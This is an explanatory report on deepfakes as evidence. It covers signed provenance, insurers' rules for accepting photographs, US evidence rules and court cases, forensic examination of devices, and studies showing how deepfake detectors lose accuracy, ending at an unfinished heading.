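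To make one common kind of proof, the software turns every step of the hashing and shrinking into equations and combines them into polynomials, which are expressions such as 3x² + 2x + 1. If the driver has cheated at any step, two polynomials that should be identical will differ. The insurer's software can compare them at a single random value of x, because two different polynomials whose highest power is d agree at no more than d values. If it picks x from N possible values, it misses the difference with a probability of at most d/N. With d at one million and N at 2^64, that is about one chance in 18 trillion. Other steps hide X and stop the driver from choosing the polynomials after learning x.

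The drawback is that making the proof takes far more computing than making the edit. The equations have to cover the hash of all the color values in the photograph, and a 12-megapixel photograph has 36 million of them. Checking the proof can be quick. An edit can also be misleading even if its proof is valid. The driver could crop out a second car that caused the collision and still prove that the rest came from a signed photograph.

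Hiding who took a picture is a separate problem, because a proof that conceals other information may still reveal whose key signed the picture. Microsoft has released prototype software to protect the signer's identity while letting others verify that a file is authentic. C2PA also lets people omit their names and remove sensitive information, such as a location, but the manifest must show that something was removed.

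### Refusing unsigned records or preferring signed ones

An insurer that prefers signed photographs could refuse any photograph without an acceptable signature, or it could pay claims with signed photographs faster and examine the rest.

Official guidance fits the preference rule better. The NSA and its partners say that missing provenance should not automatically make media less trustworthy, because people may leave it out for privacy or because their equipment can't add it. They recommend combining provenance with detection, education and legislation. For a wider survey, they refer readers to *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (AI 100-4, 2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

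Young and colleagues also want to stop people from discrediting genuine unsigned media, and they mention citizens who record human rights abuses without access to signing tools. They are strict about which results a public checking tool should display, but not about which recordings people may use as evidence. C2PA describes its standard as voluntary.

The general argument for a strict requirement is that fraudsters will choose the easiest route. If an insurer still accepts unsigned photographs, somebody with a fake can send it unsigned. A strict requirement is easier to defend when the institution provides the means of capture. A passport office that takes every applicant's photograph at its own counter doesn't need to accept one from home.

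A preference rule can make that route harder, however, because the insurer has fewer genuine photographs to examine alongside the fakes. In the earlier example, 100 of 10,000 photographs were fake, and the detector caught 90% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 5% of the genuine photographs. If half the honest customers send signed photographs and all the fakes arrive unsigned, the insurer runs the detector only on the unsigned photographs, of which 4,950 are genuine and 100 are fake. It flags 90 fakes and about 248 genuine photographs, so about 27% of the flagged photographs are fake, compared with 15% when everyone's photographs went through the detector. If nine in ten honest customers sign, the share rises to about 65% with the same detector.

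A strict gate would stop all 100 fakes in this example. It would also turn away 4,950 honest customers if half could sign, or 990 if nine in ten could, and they would need a fallback route. Both rules look better here than they would in practice because the example assumes that no fraudster can get a signature. Somebody could stage a scene, sign the photograph and get the faster service, so the insurer should still check some signed claims at random more closely.

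Either rule also requires the institution to handle files carefully. The NSA's first recommendation to organizations is to keep metadata intact as files move through their systems, including when they exchange files with suppliers. An insurer whose upload page compresses every image would break the signatures on its customers' photographs. The NSA also recommends storing originals securely, preferably in a read-only format, so staff can look up a picture that later turns up elsewhere without its credentials.

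A preference rule may become stricter over time without anyone deciding to tighten it. The NSA warns that if Content Credentials become widespread, the public may come to suspect anything that lacks them. Governments are already encouraging wider use. Government Communications' *Content Credentials* describes a trial that the British government announced in October 2026 to help people recognize its content. In California, according to Young and colleagues, the AI Transparency Act will require large platforms to preserve provenance data where feasible from January 2027. From 2028, it will require makers of new cameras, phones and recorders for sale in the state to let users include such data. An insurer with a preference rule could guard against this by requiring claims handlers who reject an unsigned photograph to give a reason other than the missing signature.

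## The case for questioning the source under existing evidence law

A valid signature on the bumper photograph doesn't show whether the driver staged the accident, so somebody still has to ask the insurer's questions. Some legal scholars think courts can deal with deepfakes mainly by asking questions too, without waiting for better detectors or making signatures compulsory. They would judge a recording by the person who offers it, the device it came from and other records of the same events.

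Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky (2026), in *Deepest Fakes*, test this view on the hardest case they can think of, a fake that costs nothing to make and that no detector can tell from a genuine recording. They argue that courts have long dealt with a similar problem, the lying witness. Medieval courts left the judgment to God. An accused person might have to carry a hot iron for nine paces, and three days later the court would check how the burns were healing. After the church withdrew its support for ordeals in 1215, juries had to decide, but judges came to bar witnesses they considered likely to lie, including the parties to a lawsuit, their spouses, convicted criminals and atheists. Legislatures on both sides of the Atlantic began to lift these bans in the 1840s.

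Jurors are not good at spotting liars. In research that Diamantis and colleagues cite, people were right around 54% of the time, barely better than a coin flip, and experts did not do much better. Courts hear testimony anyway, because cross-examination can expose contradictions in a story and other evidence can show that it doesn't fit the facts. Diamantis and colleagues would have jurors treat video the same way. A flawless video of a man breaking into a warehouse should not convince them if his phone records, his colleagues and a hotel receipt all place him in another city that night.

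### How far trust in recordings will fall

Cheng (2026), in *Deepfakes, Photographs, and Trust in Evidence*, starts from what he calls a base rate of trust, which is how much people trust a kind of evidence before they know anything about the particular item. People accept banknotes without much thought because counterfeits are rare, but they are warier of testimony because lying is easy. These levels of trust change with technology. A printed letterhead was once harder to forge than a handwritten note, but cheap color printers reversed that. Cheng expects that as deepfakes spread, jurors will trust video less, and a party who wants them to believe a video will need a credible witness to support it.

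Starting with less trust in video also makes jurors more responsive to other evidence. Suppose a juror is 99% sure that a video is genuine, then learns of a phone record that is ten times as likely if the video is fake. The odds that it is genuine fall from 99 to 1 to 9.9 to 1, so the juror should still be about 91% sure. A juror who starts at 80% should drop to about 29%. If the phone record is instead ten times as likely if the video is genuine, the second juror should rise to about 98%.

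Courts once made photographs depend on witnesses in this way. Under the theory of "pictorial testimony", a witness swore that a photograph was a fair and accurate picture of what the witness had seen, and the photograph merely illustrated the testimony. Cheng thinks this was backwards, since the photograph was usually more reliable than the witness. The theory also didn't work for security cameras, which often film events that nobody sees. Courts therefore developed the "silent witness" theory, which admits a recording if the process that made it was reliable enough. If convincing fakes become free and undetectable, Cheng says, the older theory will prove right. He allows that good detectors or signatures from phones could preserve some trust in images.

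Daniel Capra, a law professor who drafts proposals as reporter for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, replies that jurors will fall for deepfakes for a long time before they adjust their trust. He adds that a lower base rate would apply to genuine and fake videos alike, and that Cheng's approach would let lawyers routinely dismiss real recordings as fake.

As the arithmetic above shows, evidence about the source can still separate genuine videos from fake ones, but only if somebody has such evidence. A researcher quoted by the University of Colorado Boulder fears that jurors will give little or no weight to authentic footage.

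The delay is a more serious problem for Cheng. He compares deepfakes to mistaken eyewitnesses, whom jurors also trust too much and courts generally handle without special rules. Yet jurors have had centuries to learn about eyewitnesses and still overrate them. Cheng himself notes that New Jersey's highest court responded by requiring jury instructions and a screening hearing before a judge. He also worries that, in a polarized society, some jurors may reject a genuine video because of who is offering it.

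### What the US rules ask for

Suppose a prosecutor wants to show a jury a bystander's phone video of a fight outside a bar. Under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the prosecutor needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the video shows that fight. State courts have their own versions of Rule 901, usually with very similar wording, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Ongoing Fight to Keep Evidence Intact*.

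Rule 901(b) lists ten examples of evidence that satisfies the authentication requirement. The simplest, in 901(b)(1), is testimony from a witness with knowledge, such as the bystander saying "I filmed this, and it shows what I saw." Under 901(b)(4), the prosecutor can point to distinctive details, such as a broken sign above the door and a jacket that police later found in the defendant's flat. Under 901(b)(5), someone who knows the defendant's voice can identify it. Rule 901(b)(9) covers evidence that a process or system produces accurate results. If the video came from the bar's security camera, the manager could explain how the system records and stores footage.

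Courts rely heavily on witnesses even when the evidence comes from a machine. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* examines 19 federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 that discussed the rule, which covers evidence produced by a process or system. Nearly all concerned evidence from computers, phones, GPS units or similar devices. Only two of the parties offering the evidence had relied on that rule, while 13 of the opinions discussed a witness with knowledge.

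A witness who identifies a voice on a recording can be honestly mistaken. In *Burnley v. Valentin*, a 2026 federal case in Virginia, a man said that a recording of a phone call was a deepfake of his voice. The judge held a hearing and accepted the recording because somebody who knew the voice had identified it. Capra objects that a good deepfake will fool that kind of witness.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, thinks judges can deal with this without a new rule. In a talk summarized in Starling Lab's *This Isn’t Our First Rodeo* (2026), she suggests that they accept a witness's testimony that a video is authentic only if the witness was at the scene. A minority of judges already read the rule this way. Under their reading, a friend who merely recognizes the defendant on screen could not authenticate the video. A genuine video would also be harder to use when the person who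 filmed it is anonymous or dead.

Rule 104(b) then divides the decision between judge and jury. It applies when an item matters only if some other fact is true, as the video matters only if it really shows the fight. Once the prosecutor has met the Rule 901(a) standard, the jury decides whether the video shows the fight. A judge who suspects a fake may therefore have to let the jury see it. The defense can cross-examine the bystander, call its own expert and urge the jury to ignore the video. Draft Rule 901(c) would require stronger proof that a recording is authentic once an opponent had produced actual evidence of fakery.

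Two 2017 additions to the Federal Rules of Evidence let a party authenticate electronic evidence without calling a witness. Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify in writing that a record, such as the log of a building's key-card reader, was produced by an electronic system that gives accurate results. Rule 902(14) lets an examiner certify that data copied from a phone match the original, normally by comparing hashes. The other side must get notice and a fair chance to challenge the certificate.

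A certificate can still be insufficient. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* describes a federal judge in New York who refused to approve spreadsheets of encrypted messages in advance because the certificate did not establish where the information came from or whether it was reliable. A court in Mississippi likewise found that data on a UPS truck's movements could not be admitted on certificates alone because the certificates did not address the system's accuracy. FindLaw points out that even a proper hash certificate shows only that the copy matches the source file, not that the source file is genuine.

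### Proving the chain of custody

The bystander films the fight on Saturday and hands the phone to the police on Tuesday. An officer writes down who handed it over and when, seals it in a bag and signs it into a storeroom. Everyone who later takes it out signs the log with the time and the reason. A forensic examiner copies the data, records the hash and works on the copy, so the original stays unchanged. At trial, the prosecutor can prove the chain of custody with the log and testimony from people who handled the phone, and usually doesn't need to call all of them.

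US courts generally treat a gap in the chain of custody as a question of weight, so the jury still sees the item but may trust it less. A judge can exclude the item if the gap leaves too much doubt about what it is. For a digital file, a gap matters much more before someone records a hash than after. If the log has no entries for Thursday but the file's hash on Friday matches the one from Tuesday, nobody altered the file on Thursday. But the bystander or a friend could have changed the video or swapped it for another between Saturday and Tuesday, and Tuesday's hash can't rule that out. The prosecutor has to cover that period with testimony or with traces on the phone.

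The silent witness theory relaxes these requirements for security footage. Delfino notes in *Litigation Strategies for Deepfake Evidence* that many courts may still ask for proof that nobody altered the footage, which gives an opponent a way to attack a deepfake. Who had the file can matter as much as how long they had it. In *Matter of M.S.*, New York's highest court rejected videos partly because someone with technical skills had held them.

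### Examining the source device

Lars Daniel regards examining the device as the only consistently reliable way to resolve serious disputes over whether an image is genuine. He bases this on more than sixteen years of examining digital evidence.

On the bystander's phone, the video should fit into the numbered sequence of files in the camera roll, and any message he says he sent with it should be in the messaging database and perhaps in a backup. The examiner can also check the file system, where the operating system records when the file was created and which application produced it. A video saved from a website should leave a different record from one made by the camera app. Location data and network logs can show whether the phone was near the bar.

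To fool the examiner, a forger would have to make all these records agree, including some the forger may not know about and others stored on other people's computers. If the same video arrives as an email attachment, the examiner has only the picture, the sound and any remaining metadata, which are easy to edit. Daniel says such a file is very difficult, perhaps impossible, to authenticate rigorously.

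The device can also contain a misleading original, such as a photograph of an AI-generated image on a monitor. Daniel says an experienced examiner can often, but not always, find signs of this. By trial, the owner may have lost, reset or traded in the phone. Searching it also exposes a great deal of private information about the owner, who may only have witnessed a fight.

Sometimes the person who most needs the examination can't get it. In *United States v. Martinez*, a 2026 California case, the defendant said that wiretap recordings were fraudulent or AI-generated and asked to inspect the equipment that captured them. The judge refused, reasoning that the government could authenticate the recordings by describing its system and that the defendant could put his arguments to the jury. That may have been a sensible response to a speculative request, but it left the defendant to dispute the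 recordings without inspecting equipment that might have shown whether he was right.

### Questions under oath

In *Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield*, the stiff, badly synchronized figures in the videos made the judge suspicious, but she also relied heavily on questioning the plaintiffs. At a hearing in June 2025, plaintiff Maridol Mendones said that some of the witnesses in the suspect exhibits had died or that she could not contact them. The judge then ordered the plaintiffs to answer a series of questions under oath.

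According to Michael Berman, who quotes the order at length, Mendones then declared that four of the videos involved AI and blamed Geri Haas, the supposed speaker, for supplying her testimonial in that form. But the metadata of one Haas video listed an iPhone 6 Plus running iOS 12.5.5, and Apple's AI features require at least an iPhone 15 Pro and iOS 18. The judge found the explanation unbelievable. The plaintiffs also swore that two exhibits came from an Instagram chat and a Zoom chat, although both images seemed to show the same messaging platform.

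The phone model mismatch damaged Mendones's story but did not show how the video was made. Someone could have made it with another company's software, and the judge suspected that someone had added metadata to the files later. Berman compares the mismatch to *Rossbach v. Montefiore*, in which an expert showed that the plaintiff's iPhone 5 could not have displayed an emoji in an allegedly harassing message.

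The plaintiffs contested the judge's tentative ruling but did not come to the hearing on September 9, and she dismissed the case. According to eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025), she declined to refer them for prosecution because that would be "simultaneously too severe and not sufficiently remedial". Futurism's *Burden of Spoof* reports that she refused in November to reconsider the dismissal. Capra calls the deepfake one of the worst ever, and a careful liar would have prepared a story that matched the metadata, so *Mendones* is weak evidence that questioning would expose a better deepfake.

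*DeMissie v. Ford* shows how the same approach can protect a genuine recording. The casino's forensic analyst and the police vouched for their footage. The plaintiff made his deepfake claim in a motion accusing the other side of destroying or altering evidence, so he had to show that tampering was more likely than not, and the judge held that his personal belief was not enough. The casino was defending itself, and a plaintiff without money for an expert would struggle to test its analyst's claims, but the police declaration and the judge's own viewing of the footage made the result easier to trust.

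Such questioning takes time, which an urgent hearing may not allow. Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana appeal judge quoted in the committee's papers, says that his wife could clone his voice with cheap software, fake a threatening message and take it to any courthouse. He thinks a judge would sign a restraining order against him every time. Schlegel could challenge the recording later, but he might already have had to leave his home.

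### What the judges' survey can show

The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, ran the January 2026 survey of judges and received 931 responses, a 45% response rate. Of the 15 judges who had encountered a challenge, ten reported only one, another reported two, and four reported three or four, for a total of 24 to 28 challenges over two years.

Pfefferkorn takes these numbers as a sign that the expected wave of fakes has not reached the federal courts. She suspects that lawyers' professional duties are part of the reason, because a lawyer who knowingly offers false evidence risks losing the right to practice. She knew of no lawyer who had knowingly tried to submit a deepfake, though a few people representing themselves had.

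Among judges who had never faced a challenge, 82% said they would require some initial showing from the challenger before looking into it. Of those who specified what they would want, 42% described minimal evidence, such as an affidavit, 35% described an argument or a reason for suspicion, and only 3% would insist on an expert. Among judges who had faced a challenge, eight had required an initial showing and nine had not.

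The survey missed any fake that nobody challenged, and more than half of the judges did not reply. It also left out state courts, where *Mendones* and several other known disputes arose.

*United States v. Hernandez* is a disturbing example of what court records can leave out. An informant gave the US government false audiovisual evidence, which led to the indictment of an innocent person. The government later moved to dismiss the case without explaining why, and the docket contains no decision about whether the evidence was authentic. The facts came out in open court only in January 2026, when the informant was sentenced for obstruction of justice. The researchers found the case because a judge mentioned it in the survey.

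The survey's count may also include disputes that had little to do with deepfakes. The researchers could trace only four of the cases that judges named, and one of those was an argument about a zoomed-in clip of footage the court had already admitted.

*Hernandez* is a difficult case for people who rely on cross-examination, because a federal grand jury decides whether to indict after hearing from the prosecution, with no defense lawyer present to question the source. Investigators would have had to test the informant's recordings before taking them to the grand jury.

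Canadian courts have even less experience. Mach (2026), in *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada's rules*, reports that no Canadian court had yet published a civil ruling on an attempt to use deepfake evidence. Emily Hazlett, a litigator Mach interviewed, warns against taking comfort from that, since a successful deepfake would go undetected.

The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees the country's federally appointed judges, published guidance on digital media evidence on October 20, 2026. Mach (2026), in *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*, reports that the guidance includes checklists for evidence that a party openly made with AI and for evidence that somebody may be passing off as genuine. In a similar aid, a US group that includes the National Center for State Courts tells judges to ask where an item came from, who had access to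 it, whether anyone changed it and what else supports it.

Checklists help judges apply existing law, but they don't fix its flaws. Kelly Friedman, another litigator Mach interviewed, points out that the Canada Evidence Act presumes electronic evidence to be authentic if the system that stored it was working properly. That presumption can cover fakes, because a working phone stores them as reliably as genuine videos.

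### Calling back before a payment

A company can question the source much faster than a court can. Suppose a finance clerk gets a video call from someone who looks and sounds like the company's director and wants an urgent transfer to a new account. The clerk does a callback check by ending the call and calling the director on the number in the company's own records. The clerk must not use a number from the call or a related email, because an impostor could have supplied it.

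This check doesn't depend on how convincing the fake face is. To get past it, the impostor would have to take over the director's phone line or change the number in the company's records beforehand. The company should therefore verify any change to a stored number through a contact it already trusts, and it can ask a second employee to approve large payments. The same method works when a supplier appears to send new bank details. It fails if the clerk is afraid to hang up on the boss, so the director has to tell staff in advance that nobody will get into trouble for calling back.

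A callback works against impostors because the real director can say that the request was false. It is much less useful to the insurer with the photograph of the crushed bumper. If the driver faked the photograph, a claims handler who rings the number on file will just reach the driver, so the handler would learn more by asking to see the car.

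## How fast detectors lose accuracy

During 2024, researchers collected deepfakes circulating on social media and tested the leading detectors on them. People who argue that detectors fail outside the laboratory often cite this collection, Deepfake-Eval-2024. According to Miyachi and Uys, the best open-source detectors lost 45% to 50% of the AUROC they had reached on academic test sets. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, so a detector that fell from 96% to 48% would be useless. The best open-source detectors had an AUROC of 56% on the images and 63% on the videos. The best commercial detectors reached 90% and 79%, though none classified 90% of the files correctly.

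That fall may have happened because newer generators made the fakes, because the fakes showed things the detectors had rarely seen in training, or because social media apps had compressed them. Only new generators make a detector worse as time passes, so the fall isn't a reliable measure of how fast detectors go out of date. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) point out in *DF26* that collections of this kind often don't record which generator made each fake, which makes it hard to separate the causes afterward.

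An insurer needs to know why its detector is losing accuracy, because the remedy depends on the cause. A detector that fails on images from new generators needs more frequent updates. If it fails on compressed photographs, the insurer needs a different detector or the original files from customers.

### Compression, editing and unfamiliar pictures

Researchers can isolate the effect of compression fairly easily by compressing the same fakes and running the same detector again. Miyachi and Uys did this with BitMind's image detector on a benchmark from the identity-verification company Sumsub. The fakes were photographs in which a program, either SimSwap or Inswapper, had replaced the face. BitMind's AUROC was 93.6% on the original images, 85.5% after ordinary JPEG compression and 79.9% after shrinking to 128 pixels. An older detector, SBI, fell from 85.7% to 36.1% on the shrunken images, which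 is worse than guessing because it usually scored a genuine face as more suspicious than a fake one.

Some edits make detection easier. BitMind's AUROC rose to 99.6% after a face-enhancement program processed the images, perhaps because that program is itself a neural network and leaves its own traces.

In the same benchmark, BitMind's accuracy varied with the source of the pictures. It scored 98.9% when the face-swapping program Inswapper put new faces into a collection of celebrity portraits, but 77.1% when Inswapper put them into FairFace, another public collection of faces. Neither test added compression. Miyachi and Uys suspect that FairFace's low resolution explains part of the gap, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of subject matter. Still, a photograph of a crushed bumper differs from a celebrity portrait much more than any picture in FairFace does.

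A fraudster can also edit a fake to get it past a detector. In another test, Miyachi and Uys ran BitMind on images to which other researchers had added faint noise designed to fool seven other detectors. With the strongest noise, BitMind's AUROC fell from 96.9% to 69.5%. At a false alarm rate of 1%, its detection rate fell from 71% to 11%.

Compression can also inflate a detector's score in the laboratory. Miyachi and Uys mention an analysis that found that differences in compression and resolution had distorted results on GenImage, a popular set of more than a million images. If the fakes in a test set are in one format and the genuine photographs in another, a detector can score very well by recognizing the format. When it later does badly on files outside the laboratory, it may seem outdated, although its original score was too high.

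New generators are only part of the problem. The best evidence is that newer detectors still miss many older fakes. BitMind's detectors from April 2026 were about two years newer than the fakes in Deepfake-Eval-2024. They reached an AUROC of 91.5% on its images and 82.2% on its videos, as good as or slightly better than the best commercial detector in the original study. But at a false alarm rate of 1%, they caught 58% of the fake images and only 24% of the fake videos.

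### Generators in order of release date

To measure decay over time, researchers would have to freeze a detector and test it on images from generators in order of release date, keeping the subject matter similar and the compression the same. Few studies come close to this. Miyachi and Uys cite one in which detectors trained on pre-2023 data did measurably worse on fakes from 2024 and 2025. They also mention AI-GenBench, a benchmark that lets developers train detectors on images from generators released before a cutoff date and test them on images from later ones.

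The broadest comparison by generator release date is *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Ren and several co-authors work at Scam.ai, an anti-fraud company. They tested 16 detection methods, some in several versions and none retrained, on twelve datasets with images from 291 generators. The best method averaged 75.0% accuracy across the datasets and the worst 37.5%. Average accuracy fell from about 79% on generators released in 2020 and 2021 to about 38% on those from 2024. If the decline had been steady, detectors would have lost 10 to 14 percentage points a year.

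The decline was far from steady, and the generators people now use were among the hardest to detect. The detectors averaged 87% on ProGAN, an early generator, and 73% on version 1.4 of Stable Diffusion. They averaged 24% on Midjourney v7, 21% on Flux Dev, 19% on Imagen 4 and 18% on Firefly v4. Guessing would get 50% on an even mix of real and fake images, so these low figures are probably the shares of fakes the detectors caught.

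Part of this loss comes from the threshold. Ren and colleagues used 0.5 for every detector, as someone who had just downloaded one might. On some datasets, a detector had an AUROC above 80% but an accuracy below 50%. An insurer could recover some of the lost accuracy by setting its own threshold.

Accuracy also varied widely around the average. One detector, SAFE, got nearly 100% on images from OpenAI's GPT-4o and 3% on a collection from 46 other generators, many of them recent. Three versions of another detector, AIDE, share the same design and differ only in their training images. The version trained on images from ProGAN, a 2017 generator, got 98% on the GPT-4o images, while the version trained on images from the much newer Stable Diffusion 1.4 got 51%, so age alone can't explain the differences in accuracy. A detector works when a new generator happens to leave traces like those in the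 detector's training images, and an insurer can't tell from the average whether its own detector will work.

Miyachi and Uys ran detectors of different ages on one set of recent fakes. BitMind's image detector from November 2025 had an AUROC of 84.2%, the January 2026 version 89.1% and the April version 90.2%. For video, with fakes from generators such as Sora 2 and Veo 3.1, the three versions scored 86.4%, 90.4% and 93.6%. A user who skipped five months of updates would therefore have lost six or seven points. BitMind was testing its own product, and the later versions had an advantage from their training. Even so, the loss is smaller than the 14 points that the company's image detector lost when the Sumsub images were shrunk.

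### Nine detectors on the videos of early 2026

The most recent video benchmark, DF26, controls for subject matter and compression better than most. Shykula and colleagues started with 271 genuine clips of one person speaking to a camera, at a podium or in a studio. Google's Gemini described each clip, and seven video generators made matching fakes from the descriptions. The three open-source generators also made fakes that started from the real clip's first frame, bringing the total to 2,420. All the clips, real and fake, are silent, five seconds long, and in the same resolution and compression format.

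Shykula and colleagues then tested nine published detectors. The detectors' AUROCs ranged from 75.6% to 94.3% on CelebDF++, a 2025 collection of swapped and animated faces, and from 44.0% to 69.7% on DF26. The detector that did best on CelebDF++ fell from 94.3% to 49.8% on DF26, about what random guessing would score.

But all nine detectors were trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 dataset in which software altered the face in an otherwise genuine video. In DF26, the whole scene is generated. The test therefore combined newer generators with a different kind of fake. The kind of fake seems to matter a great deal, because the same detectors scored well on CelebDF++, where faces were swapped or animated with programs much newer than those behind the training data.

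As with images, the scores depended heavily on the generator. One detector that looks for changes between frames had an AUROC of 92.9% on videos that Alibaba's Wan 2.2 made from text, but 26.7% on Google's Veo 3.1. Both detectors of that type scored about 22 points lower on the four commercial generators than on the three open-source ones. Shykula and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this gap, because the two groups differ in other ways. For example, the commercial generators made no podium scenes because the platform's rules prohibited them.

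### What people can still see

DF26 also tested how well people spot fakes. Student volunteers, probably about 118 and mostly from technical universities, labeled clips from DF26 and two other collections as real or fake. They spotted 52.6% of the fakes in DF26, compared with 74.5% in CelebDF++ and 69.8% in DeepSpeak v2. They recognized genuine clips about equally well in all three, with 76.0% correct in DF26.

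The students detected fakes better than Shykula and colleagues suggest when they call the result barely above chance. They labeled 52.6% of the fake DF26 clips as fake, but only 24% of the genuine ones. If they had been unable to see any difference, the two rates would have been about the same. Counting both kinds of clip equally, they were right about 64% of the time.

When Lightricks' LTX 2.3 generated videos from the first frame of a real clip, the students flagged 25.2% of them, almost the same as their rate for genuine videos, but three of the nine detectors scored between 79.5% and 83.8%. The students caught 76.5% of the fakes made with xAI's Grok Imagine, while eight of the nine detectors did worse than guessing. A suspicious claims handler and a detector can therefore catch different fakes, which is a reason to use both.

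Newer fakes aren't always harder for people either. In the same sessions, the students caught only half of the fakes from SimSwap, a face-swapping program from 2020, though that figure is based on just 38 answers. The students couldn't hear the speaker or watch for more than five seconds at a time, and they knew that some of the clips were fake. A juror would normally get a longer clip with sound, but might have no reason to suspect a fake.

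### How much retraining recovers

Shykula and colleagues retrained the best detector on a small part of DF26 to find out how much of the failure came from old training data. The new fakes were 71 podium videos from one open-source generator, Tencent's HunyuanVideo 1.5. They then tested the detector on the other two kinds of scene. Its AUROC rose from 66.5% to 96.8% on Grok Imagine, from 76.6% to 95.6% on Veo 3.1, and from 88.3% to 93.1% on Wan 2.6, although it had not been trained on videos from any of these three generators.

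The choice of training generator mattered a lot. Retraining on HunyuanVideo raised the detector's average score across all seven generators from 76.0% to 82.3%. Wan 2.2 raised it only to 76.6%, and LTX 2.3, the newest of the seven, lowered it to 72.3%. Retraining on the newest fakes can therefore make a detector worse overall. Even the detector retrained on HunyuanVideo scored slightly lower than before on Kling 3.0, at 69.9%.

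Retraining detectors on part of Deepfake-Eval-2024 had mixed results. An open-source video detector's AUROC rose from 63% to 82%, but the best retrained image detector reached only 73%, compared with 90% for the best commercial one.

Miyachi and Uys also tested BitMind's April 2026 detectors on fakes from late June and early July, more than two months after the company had frozen them. At the default threshold, the detectors caught 92.3% of about 16,000 images and 80.0% of about 17,000 videos, and the rates hardly changed over the three weeks. This is the best sign that a detector can remain useful for a couple of months without an update. But the fakes came from the competition that supplies BitMind's training data, so they may resemble the fakes the detectors were trained on. The test also contained no genuine files, so the false alarm rate on files of this kind is unknown, and a detector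 that flags nearly everything would also have scored well.

### The gap after a new generator

None of these studies directly measures the time between a generator's release and when a detector works on it, but they suggest that it varies widely. A detector trained on videos from HunyuanVideo 1.5 in November 2025, the month it was released, could have worked on Veo 3.1 and Grok Imagine as soon as they appeared in January. It would still have performed poorly on Kling 3.0, released in February.

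To cover a generator like Kling, a detector's developer needs examples of its output. Collecting them from a public service can take an afternoon, but the developer might not be allowed to train on them. Shykula and colleagues made their commercial videos through the platform Higgsfield, whose terms forbid using the videos to train or improve other models. Researchers may therefore test a detector on those videos but not train it on them, so the gap in accuracy could last longer than the technical work needed to close it.

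The developer then has to train, test and release the new version. The three BitMind image detectors that Miyachi and Uys compared were released two and three months apart. If the company released nothing in between, a customer could have waited that long for protection against a generator the company already knew about. An institution that downloads a free detector and never replaces it may never get that protection. Ren and colleagues say that moderators and investigators usually use such detectors without retraining them, because they lack the data or expertise.

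An insurer could measure the gap by testing its detector every month on a few hundred fakes from each major new generator, sent through its own upload page so that they get the usual compression. The results would show when a detector update had started to work.

### A ceiling on every detector

So far, the failures have come from particular detectors, and a better one might have succeeded. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proved in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* that a limit also applies to all detectors, including ones not yet invented. Their paper is about text, but the mathematics applies equally to images, video and sound.

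The limit depends on how much synthetic and genuine files differ overall, which mathematicians measure with the total variation distance, T. It is the largest difference between detection rate and false alarm rate that any possible detector could achieve. If fakes follow exactly the same patterns as genuine files, T is 0, and if no fake could ever pass for a genuine file, T is 1. The AUROC of any detector is then at most

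1/2 + T − T²/2.

The formula above comes from plotting the detection rate d against the false alarm rate f. Varying the detector's threshold traces a curve, and the AUROC is the area under it. By the definition of T, d is at most f + T, so the curve cannot rise above the line that starts at height T and reaches the top of the graph at f = 1 − T. The triangle above this line has two short sides of length 1 − T, so its area is (1 − T)²/2. Since the whole graph has an area of 1, the area under the curve is at most 1 − (1 − T)²/2, which expands to the formula.

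With T = 0.2, the ceiling is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02, or 68%. For example, suppose that 20 of every 100 fakes contain a flaw that no genuine photograph has, and 20 of every 100 genuine photographs contain a detail that no generator can produce. The other 80 in each group are indistinguishable. If a detector compares one fake and one genuine photograph picked at random, the fake has the flaw 20% of the time, and the detector gets the pair right. Another 16% of the time, the fake has no flaw but the genuine photograph has the detail, so the detector is right again. In the remaining 64% of pairs, the detector has to guess and is right half the time, which adds 32% and brings the total to 68%.

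An institution that can't tolerate many false alarms is in an even worse position. With T = 0.2 and a false alarm rate of 1%, no detector can catch more than 21% of the fakes.

Nobody knows T for today's generators, but a detector's AUROC sets a minimum for it. On DF26, the retrained detector's AUROC of 95.6% on Veo 3.1 requires a T of at least 0.70. The best of the nine original detectors on Kling 3.0 scored 72.1%, which requires a T of at least 0.25. The true value for Kling may be much higher, and a better detector could show that. These minimums could be too high, because the genuine clips in DF26 come from older public datasets and a detector might be picking up something about those datasets. Still, the results don't suggest that generators have reached the theoretical limit.

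The formula also explains why compression is so damaging. If an app processes real and fake pictures in the same way, T can fall but can't rise, so no detector can recover the information that compression destroys. A watermark keeps T high for as long as it survives, however realistic the pictures become.

### More files from the same source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that the limit becomes much less severe when a detector can examine several samples from the same source, because even a small difference between real and synthetic files becomes easier to detect with more samples.

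Suppose a claimant sends ten photographs, all genuine or all fake, and 20% of each kind are recognizable as before. The chance that all ten are ambiguous is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. T for the batch is therefore about 0.89, and the ceiling on AUROC rises from 68% to 99.4%.

The improvement is slower when no single photograph is conclusive. Suppose a certain faint noise pattern appears in 60% of fakes and 40% of genuine photographs. T is again 0.2. Counting how many of the ten photographs have the pattern raises T to about 0.47 and the ceiling to about 86%. With a hundred photographs, the ceiling is above 99%.

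These calculations assume that the photographs are independent, but ten pictures of the same invented dent are not. Neighboring frames of a video are even more alike, so a hundred frames give the detector much less information than a hundred separate videos would. A fraudster can also send nine genuine photographs of the car and one fake photograph of the damage. The argument is more useful to a newsroom checking an account that has posted hundreds of supposedly original pictures than to a court with a single recording. It also fails completely if T is exactly 0, because there is then no difference to add up.

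### What OpenAI and Meta told US judges

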